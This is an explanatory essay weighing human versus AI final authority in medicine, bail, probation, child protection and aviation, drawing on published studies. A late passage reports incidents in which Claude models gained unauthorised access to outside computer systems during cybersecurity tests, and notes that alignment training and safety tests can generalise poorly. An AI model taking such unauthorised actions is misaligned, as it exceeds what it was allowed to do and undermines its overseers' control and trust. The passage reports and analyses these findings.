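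The doctor's opinion can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases from their trial. In half, the AI gave its opinion before seeing the doctor's, and its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases. In the other half, the AI saw the doctor's answer first, and the share was 48%, despite instructions to disregard that answer. When the AI agreed with a doctor in the second group, it was often repeating the doctor's own answer. To get a useful second opinion, the hospital should give the AI the patient's file but withhold the doctor's diagnosis.

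Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, as long as radiologists make these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. This deferral rule has two options, but the smaller study by Sun and colleagues favoured adding a third, a radiologist with AI help. If better displays or training could teach radiologists to weigh the AI's predictions properly, they could add information from the clinical history, and the combination could outperform either alone.

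### Why reviewers miss the AI's mistakes

A reviewer can also trust the AI too much, which is called automation bias. Accepting bad advice gives the same result as the AI alone, rather than a worse one, as ignoring good advice does. But the review has then taken time without preventing the error.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how AI suggestions affect radiologists reading mammograms. They asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in the standard categories of suspicion, and showed them a category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Even the most experienced radiologists were therefore wrong on more than half of the mammograms where a hospital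 would most need them to correct the AI.

Two randomised trials in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues show the benefit and the danger of AI for similar groups of doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using it. In the first trial, doctors who could use GPT-4o scored about 71% on diagnostic cases, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. The gain was far larger than in the first American trial, which suggests that AI helps most where doctors would otherwise do poorly.

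The second trial, in 2025, tested how doctors perform when the AI's advice is wrong. All 44 doctors received AI recommendations for six cases. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases. The doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the doctors were free to ignore the recommendations or consult other sources.

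The doctors did not accept all of the AI's advice. It was wrong in half the cases, so doctors who simply copied it would probably have scored much lower than 73%. But such frequent errors also gave them plenty of reason to be suspicious. They would have had less reason to check advice that was wrong in one case out of fifty, so the trial may overstate how well they would catch the rare mistakes of an accurate system.

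Automation bias weakens the argument for human authority in a different way from the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' data. Defenders of the stakes rule might accept somewhat lower average accuracy in exchange for a safeguard against serious AI errors. If reviewers miss those errors, the patient gets the lower accuracy without the safeguard. But defenders of the competence rule can't cite automation bias as a reason to expect better accuracy without the reviewer, since a reviewer who always agrees with the AI doesn't reduce accuracy.

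The same person can have both failings, and correcting one can make the other worse. For example, three different reviewers might each check an AI's answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, 100 of which the AI got wrong.

| Reviewer | AI's mistakes corrected | AI's right answers spoiled | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 50 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 185 |
| Trusting | 5 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 104 |
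| Selective | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 78 |

A hospital with sceptical radiologists may tell them how accurate the AI is and urge them to rely on it. If they come to trust it, total mistakes fall from 185 to 104, and the hospital will probably consider the training a success. But 95 of the AI's 100 mistakes now reach patients, up from 50. Patients could be worse off if a few of those 45 extra mistakes are fatal and most of the correct AI answers that the radiologists used to overrule led only to needless tests.

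The selective reviewer does better on both counts than the AI alone, and the evidence doesn't rule out that such reviewers exist. A hospital can look for them with planted test cases, as long as it scores each radiologist separately on cases where the AI's advice is correct and cases where it is incorrect. Radiologists whose corrections don't make up for the right answers they change to wrong ones could still give the AI facts from the patient's history, which is where the radiologists in the Agarwal experiment had something to add.

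## Human overrides in courts and probation

Courts and probation services have let officials override risk scores for years, and many have recorded what happened afterwards. Their records can show how human override works in real decisions, but they are little guide to what current AI can do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that most risk tools now in use are old statistical formulas, and they could find only one agency using advanced machine learning, the Pennsylvania parole board. One widely used US bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and record.

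These formulas are only moderately accurate. Researchers usually measure their accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A review of six bail tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. A well-informed official therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score, probably more than a doctor has with a current AI system.

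### Judging decisions when one outcome is hidden

It is hard to compare a judge with an algorithm because nobody finds out how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people and the judge jails 20 of them, researchers can see only how the other 80 behaved. The record of those 80 will make the algorithm look better than it is if the judge was good at identifying the dangerous defendants.

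*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a way around this problem. It studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. If the study had only assumed the best or the worst about how every detained defendant would have behaved if released, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

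The solution relies on the court assigning cases almost at random among judges. People arrested at the same time and place could get any of them, so all the judges see a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release almost everybody, so their cases show how almost all defendants behave when released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit a new offence or miss court if released. They repeated this for defendants below a given risk score to see how the algorithm would have done if it had released exactly those people.

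They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would therefore do as well as the algorithm on this test.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate. On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%, above the 14.7% estimated for all defendants, so releasing everyone would have lowered the rate. The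 total number of incidents would still have risen because more people would have been free.

The weakest part of the method is the extended trend line. Drawing it differently lowers the estimate from 14.7% to 13.5%. But even when the line was extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with as few assumptions as possible about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

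### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group more likely to have done better than the algorithm and a group that had very probably done worse. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. Experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

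The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they considered helped them. The worse judges did less well than the model of theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

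The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

Grove and Meehl left open whether "broken leg" overrides improve accuracy. The bail results suggest that extra facts can help but that most judges used them badly. A court might therefore want to let only its best judges override. Judges' performance in the first half of the period predicted their performance in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for chance), so the differences between them weren't just luck. But even an average of about 610 cases per judge was too few to identify the best ones with confidence.

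### Officers' choices and category rules

Probation is easier to study because people on probation already live in the community, where researchers can see who gets arrested again. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues examined 259,571 people on US federal supervision in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020). Officers score each person on 15 items, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely officers supervise them. Officers overrode the level in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of these overrides raised it.

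Just over half of the overrides came under policies for particular categories of people, mostly those with sex offences. The others were discretionary, and officers had to justify them in writing. For the people whose level changed, the table compares how well the original and adjusted levels predicted a new arrest within two years.

| Type of override | People | Arrested again | AUC before override | AUC after override |
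|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy categories | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own choice | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The sex-offence policy assigned authority almost purely by stakes, since it set aside the formula's result for a whole category of people out of fear of one especially grave crime. Officers could choose not to apply the policy, but they nearly always applied it. The published percentages imply that about five in six people whose current conviction was for a sexual offence had their level changed under this policy.

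The policy put 93% of the people it affected on the highest level, so the level could barely distinguish between them, and an AUC close to 0.5 was almost inevitable. The records of the people it moved are more informative. The formula had rated 5,596 of the people affected as low-risk, and officers moved 90% of them straight to the highest level. Only 6.5% of the 5,596 had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone on federal supervision.

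These results count against the category rule, not officers' judgement. Discretionary overrides test that judgement better, and they also made prediction worse, though by much less. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments in which overridden people reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original risk level. If officers had been spotting danger that the formula missed, the people they moved to a higher level should have reoffended more often.

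Another possible explanation is that closer supervision prevented some of the crimes. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall rearrest rate for overridden people was 15.0% whether they were sorted by their original or adjusted levels. But the total could not have changed, because both sortings include the same people. Re-sorting does explain why the rate at the moderate level fell from 27.9% to 16.9% without anyone behaving differently, but it doesn't show whether the overridden people would have committed more crimes under lighter supervision.

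The officers' written reasons help explain the poor results. More than half concerned things the score already included, such as drug problems or a criminal record. Officers were therefore counting these twice, as the radiologists in the Agarwal experiment did with features of an X-ray. Other reasons concerned workload, such as a location-monitoring condition, which takes more of an officer's time but doesn't necessarily mean the person is more dangerous.

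Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise against banning overrides, and recommend using them sparingly. Officers who can't change a risk level might enter false answers to get the score they want, or quietly supervise low-risk people more closely than the level requires.

### Ontario, Minnesota and Ohio

Studies elsewhere have found much the same. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers 40,539 people in Ontario. Officials overrode 15.4% of risk levels and raised the level in 94.1% of those cases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals. Orton and colleagues say an override makes sense for, say, a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated. This example closely resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, but it calls for lowering the level, which officials did for fewer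 than 1% of the people in the study.

In Minnesota, committees set the risk level of people leaving prison after a sex offence. Each includes the head of the prison or treatment facility, a police officer, a treatment professional, a caseworker and a specialist in services for victims. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a 2018 study by Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque, who found that the committees overrode a risk formula about half the time and made its predictions significantly worse. Their mix of expertise did not prevent this. But only 26 of the 650 people in the study were arrested for a new sex offence within four years, and Duwe had helped develop the formula, so other researchers need to confirm the result.

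The Ohio evidence is weaker. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found that young people's original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones. According to Cohen and colleagues, staff had overridden the risk level in only 7% of the 11,008 cases, and the decline in predictive accuracy was not statistically significant.

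Excessive caution can't fully explain these results. Cohen and colleagues also describe a Canadian study of 3,646 people by Guay and Parent, in which 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level. Prediction also became less accurate in that study.

### Staff who departed from wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch a tool's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

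Staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn away reports that the system flagged as highest-risk. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

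Staff could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. They may not have noticed that a score was wrong and simply reached their own view from the file, but that would have protected the children just as well. The main limitation is that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged decisions mostly against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. The study shows that staff can compensate for faulty inputs, but not that they can improve on a tool working as intended, which is what the probation officers were trying to do.

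In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured harm to children directly. Their randomised trial covered 4,681 families or reports in another child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for some reports but not others, and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores.

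This result supports giving people a tool, but it is weaker evidence that people with the tool do better than the tool alone, because the law did not allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide by itself. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than the teams. One likely reason is that the score predicted which children would end up in foster care, while the teams could also consider which children a visit would help. Another visit may achieve little for a high-risk child whose family social workers already know well.

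### A randomised trial of a bail tool

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the PSA's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used 1,891 of these cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone.

Random assignment partly solves the problem of hidden outcomes. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. Because the cases were assigned at random, this share should be the same with and without the tool. If the judge releases 60 of the 75 without the tool and 63 with it, the tool has prevented three unnecessary demands for cash bail. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing that there are 75 such defendants or who they are.

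Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge disagreed with the tool in just over 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and the rate was about 6 percentage points lower when the judge saw it. When they disagreed, the tool was usually harsher.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out the best and worst results it could have had. Even at best, it would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the tool.

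This trial and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. If so, the county could keep the ranking and raise the cutoff. The trial's results are also interim, and Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of it covered only one judge, who may have been like the 10% who beat the algorithm in the other city.

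### Are upward overrides mistakes?

An officer who raises someone's risk level may know that the person probably won't reoffend. Like a radiologist's extra tests, the override can still be worthwhile if a missed attack is much worse than needless supervision. A large number of false alarms therefore doesn't show that officers made a mistake.

But a preference for caution doesn't explain why prediction got worse. A cautious agency could move both a person with a 7% chance of a new arrest and a person with a 28% chance up a level. Those are about the rates for people whose low and moderate ratings from the federal formula were overridden. Moving the first person above the second would make no sense unless the first person's possible crime were much more serious.

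The federal study counted every new arrest equally, so a theft mattered as much as a rape. But overrides also did badly in studies that looked at the most serious crimes. The Minnesota study counted only sexual reoffending. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of young people in which staff used overrides to raise the risk level of 74% of those with sex offences. The overrides made predictions of violent and sexual reoffending worse. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

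Overrides are easiest to call mistakes in bail decisions, because the law in that city let judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Other decisions have several legitimate aims. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges in Virginia who received risk scores at sentencing relied on them less over time and considered other factors, such as the defendant's age, gender and race. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a high score may fully accept the score but think that prison would do a young person too much harm. Researchers studying reoffending would count this as a poor prediction. Some factors, such as race, would be much harder to defend than age.

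The records also can't show whether judges and officers override to protect the public or to protect themselves, since they risk blame mainly when someone they treated leniently commits a crime. Written reasons are of limited help, because an officer is unlikely to admit to overriding for self-protection.

Even a sincere preference for caution justifies an upward override only if closer supervision prevents crime. Among the people with sex-offence overrides whom the formula had rated low-risk, 6.5% had a new arrest. If closer supervision prevented one in five of these arrests, officers would have to supervise about 77 people more closely to prevent one arrest. If it prevented none, the overrides would be a waste, however much worse a missed crime is than a false alarm. They could even do harm. McCafferty warns that treating young people as more dangerous than they are can make them more likely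 to offend. The override studies don't measure how much crime the extra supervision prevents. An agency could find out by approving a random half of the upward overrides officers request and comparing how many people in each half go on to commit a serious crime.

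## Whether tested accuracy holds when the stakes are real

The court and probation studies follow decisions about real people, but most comparisons of AI with doctors come from tests. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent comparisons, most of which used actors, simulated consultations or tidy written cases. The emergency department study by Brodeur and colleagues used real patients' records, but only 76 of them. If one in ten of those patients had a life-threatening illness, the study tested the AI on only about eight such cases.

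If a hospital gives an AI system the final say because the system outperformed doctors in tests, the hospital is assuming that the system will also outperform them with real patients, including the sickest and most unusual ones.

### From complete cases to conversations

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), a randomised trial, found a large gap between what AI models could do alone and what people achieved with them. The trial gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

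| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models are old, and current ones would probably score higher when tested without a user. But that might not help users much, because the problem arose in the conversations. A person may leave out the symptom that matters, or receive good advice and not follow it. A model that asks better questions could fix the first of these failures but not the second.

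Standard medical tests and simulated patients also did not predict these failures in the trial. That is a reason for caution about Microsoft's results, because a separate model answered MAI-DxO's questions from the case file. A real patient may misunderstand a question, forget when the pain began or be too embarrassed to answer.

On their own, the models scored much lower on choosing a course of action than on identifying the condition, and they chose the wrong course in 44% of cases. This choice matters most to a patient's safety, since someone having a heart attack needs an ambulance whether or not they know what is wrong. The trial doesn't show that the models should have decided instead of the users, because the models working alone received the full description of the case rather than a user's account of it.

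Incomplete information causes a related problem for AI systems even when no patient is involved. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases. With all the information, the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the early list of possible conditions that determines which tests a doctor orders. Marc Succi, who directs the group behind the study, gives the example of a stroke patient who waits an extra hour while the AI works through possibilities that should not have been on its list.

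The figures don't establish Succi's conclusion that models still can't reason with limited information as a doctor can, because they include no doctors' scores on the same cases. In the Boston emergency study, the AI did better than two doctors with only the information available on arrival. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also cites a study of 302 difficult published cases, in which a Google model included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions 59.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for doctors. However, a list can include the right diagnosis but omit a less likely disease that would kill the patient within hours, so someone who trusts AI to name the most probable disease may still want a doctor to check for more dangerous ones.

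### Better decisions and better outcomes

Even a correct decision may not improve a patient's health. Ranji explains that medicine has traditionally judged quality by structures, processes and outcomes. A process measure might be whether the doctor followed a guideline, and an outcome measure is whether the patient recovered. Hospitals have adopted some process measures despite weak evidence that they benefit patients, and Ranji thinks people evaluating AI may repeat the mistake.

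Ranji's example comes from primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians made fewer errors when a system called AI Consult checked their work. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% when doctors reviewed the visits, and 21.5% and 19.1% when two AI models did. A later randomised trial tested a system that *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes as essentially the same. Treatment plans improved again, but the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days did not fall significantly.

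There may still have been a small benefit. Suppose 20% of treatment plans contain an error, and one error in ten causes the treatment to fail. Reducing errors by 12.7% would then lower the failure rate by about 0.25 percentage points, for example from 4% to 3.75%. A trial would need more than 90,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large improvement in decisions can have little effect on their health.

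Ranji's objection also applies to human review, because patients may not benefit when doctors improve an AI system's treatment plans on paper. Clinicians kept the final say in the Kenya trial, so it doesn't show how patients would have fared if the AI had decided alone. Ranji asks for comparisons that measure patients' health, safety and experience of care. Until researchers carry these out, the case for giving either humans or AI the final say depends partly on the assumption that better decisions lead to better health.

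### Whether the AI's lead depends on severity

Few studies report human and AI errors separately for grave and minor cases, so we can't say with much confidence whether the AI's lead grows or shrinks as the stakes rise. Microsoft's system outperformed doctors by a wider margin on very difficult cases than on typical emergencies, but difficult cases aren't necessarily dangerous.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) shows that dangerous cases aren't always difficult ones. It graded the AI-written summaries that Google displays above search results. They earned 76.7% of the available points on simple medical questions, 28.8% on moderately complex ones and 35.7% on highly complex ones. Yet on 413 questions that called for emergency care, the summaries recommended it with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. Crushing chest pain, for example, is dangerous but easy to recognise as an emergency.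 The summaries did worse on questions where doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid. They made at least one such claim on 22.2% of those questions. The study scored only the AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors find the same questions hard.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) is a benchmark that comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting them could cause. The AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

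Wu and colleagues also gave 101 doctors six cases each and randomised their access to AI. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but many leading models did better still working alone. On average, the doctors exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all of those suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the AI's advice. The doctors and the AI therefore left out different things, and combining the doctors' plans with the AI's suggestions would have recovered much of what each had missed.

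The score gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. This is better than counting all errors equally, but one severe error still counts only as much as three moderate ones. A model could therefore outscore doctors while making more severe errors, provided it made sufficiently fewer moderate ones. The cases were also mostly puzzling problems from outpatient clinics, not emergencies. The results therefore support the AI's lead on a severity-weighted measure, but they don't establish that it leads for the most seriously ill patients.

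Wu and colleagues also rewrote each case ten times, changing details that should not have affected the advice, and every model's performance fell. So a hospital that tests an AI system on one neat version of each case will probably overestimate how well the system does on the versions that patients and doctors provide.

### Doctors' skills after routine AI use

Test results for doctors can go out of date too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. The study compared only colonoscopies done *without* AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

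A likely explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. But nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the later one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

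If the loss of skill is real, it undermines a common version of the stakes rule, in which AI handles routine cases and doctors take the serious ones. The doctors would get less practice, and the hospital would be relying on skill it measured before the AI arrived. Giving doctors the final say doesn't prevent this, because the Polish doctors had the final say throughout. A hospital could instead have doctors do some procedures without AI and keep measuring how well they do. If the AI helps, though, some patients would miss out on that benefit.

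### Conduct in one setting and another

An AI system's behaviour may also change between settings, even if its knowledge does not. Developers use alignment training to make a system act as they intend, then test whether it does. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that this training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

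In earlier experiments, Anthropic researchers trained a model on situations much like those in a test of harmful behaviour. The model then did better on that test but no better on separate audits, so the test alone would have made it look much safer than it was. Training on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, or on conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas, carried over better, even though this material looked nothing like the tests.

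Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Two systems might therefore act alike in every situation the developers trained them on but differ in one nobody had planned for.

Good test results can generalise to new conditions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. But people already knew how to measure these failures, and a new kind of high-stakes decision may bring out a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

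Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents from 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that a model can do real damage while treating its surroundings as a test. They don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour, because Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for these tests.

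This is a minor concern for a system that can only score mammograms. It matters much more for an AI agent that can order drugs, move money or change computer systems. A hospital considering such an agent needs evidence of how it behaves, as well as how accurate it is, in situations unlike the ones its developers trained it on. That evidence may become harder to collect. Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less to check.

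### Two automatic systems in aviation

Aviation has already given machines authority in emergencies, with very different results. The two systems described here follow fixed rules and are not AI in the modern sense, but they involved the same choice between human and machine.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, while the cargo jet's system issued a command to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo pilots followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

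If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would not have collided. They probably also would have avoided a collision if the cargo jet had stayed level while the other crew obeyed the controller. The disaster happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough which took priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

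Controllers direct aircraft in ordinary traffic, but the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, takes priority when a collision may be seconds away. This is the opposite of giving humans the final say when the stakes are high. The reason is partly competence, since TCAS updates its information about the other aircraft about once a second, faster than most controllers' radar. TCAS also has priority because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so a pilot who overrides one may make the other's correct instruction dangerous. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves in most aircraft, and they may refuse if it would endanger the plane. Stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS.

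The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The Lion Air pilots had not learned about MCAS in training, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

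| | TCAS | MCAS as first sold |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Years of airline use and large numbers of simulated encounters | Safety analysis that underestimated the effects of a false reading |
| Redundancy | The two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres | One sensor, although the aircraft had two |
| Task | Recommend a climb or descent to avoid another aircraft | Lower the nose, repeatedly if the reading stayed high |
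| Time to respond | Usually 15 to 35 seconds, too little for people to confer | Boeing assumed pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds |

TCAS and MCAS both had narrow tasks. This made TCAS easier to test, because engineers could simulate most of the ways two aircraft might meet. But MCAS was still unsafe, because it couldn't detect that its only source of information was wrong. The pilots had other evidence, including a warning that appeared on only one side of the cockpit. They were in the position of Meehl's observer who knows about the broken leg, except that they had to work out what was wrong while MCAS kept acting.

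Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay off if they disagree substantially. The system now acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and weakly enough that pilots can counter it with the control column. Airlines also had to train pilots on the new system.

A general medical AI system differs from TCAS in most of these respects. Its task is broad, nobody can simulate every kind of patient, and doctors usually have more than 35 seconds to decide. A narrow system that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock is much more like TCAS. Implanted defibrillators already do this without human approval, and their authority is acceptable even though the stakes are high.

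### Authority in stages

A regulator can also let an AI system make more decisions alone as evidence about it accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, oversight loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review prescriptions after the AI issues them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

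The pilot also limits what can go wrong. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app uses photographs and medical history to rate the patient's acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the AI can choose only from approved treatments, none of them oral. If the AI picks the wrong cream, the patient can usually stop using it, so a review the next day is still useful.

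How much do 100 or 500 patients tell Utah? If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0.

| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
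|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

One serious error among the 500 would raise the limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance of finding none in the first 500 patients. The first two stages can therefore reveal a common fault but would probably miss a rare one.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, each limit would double, and an error rate of 1.2% would still be plausible after 500 apparently perfect cases. Automation bias makes missed errors a realistic concern in the first stage, when the doctor sees the AI's choice before approving it. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but agreement doesn't prove that a prescription was right. Clinicians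 may also have disagreed in up to about four cases per hundred patients, and Utah would need to know how many of those disagreements were serious.

The weekly samples could eventually provide stronger evidence, but if doctors checked 50 prescriptions a week, they would need 60 weeks to reach 3,000, which is longer than the pilot will last. With 1,000 prescriptions a week, a sample of 50 would also catch only about one in twenty errors.

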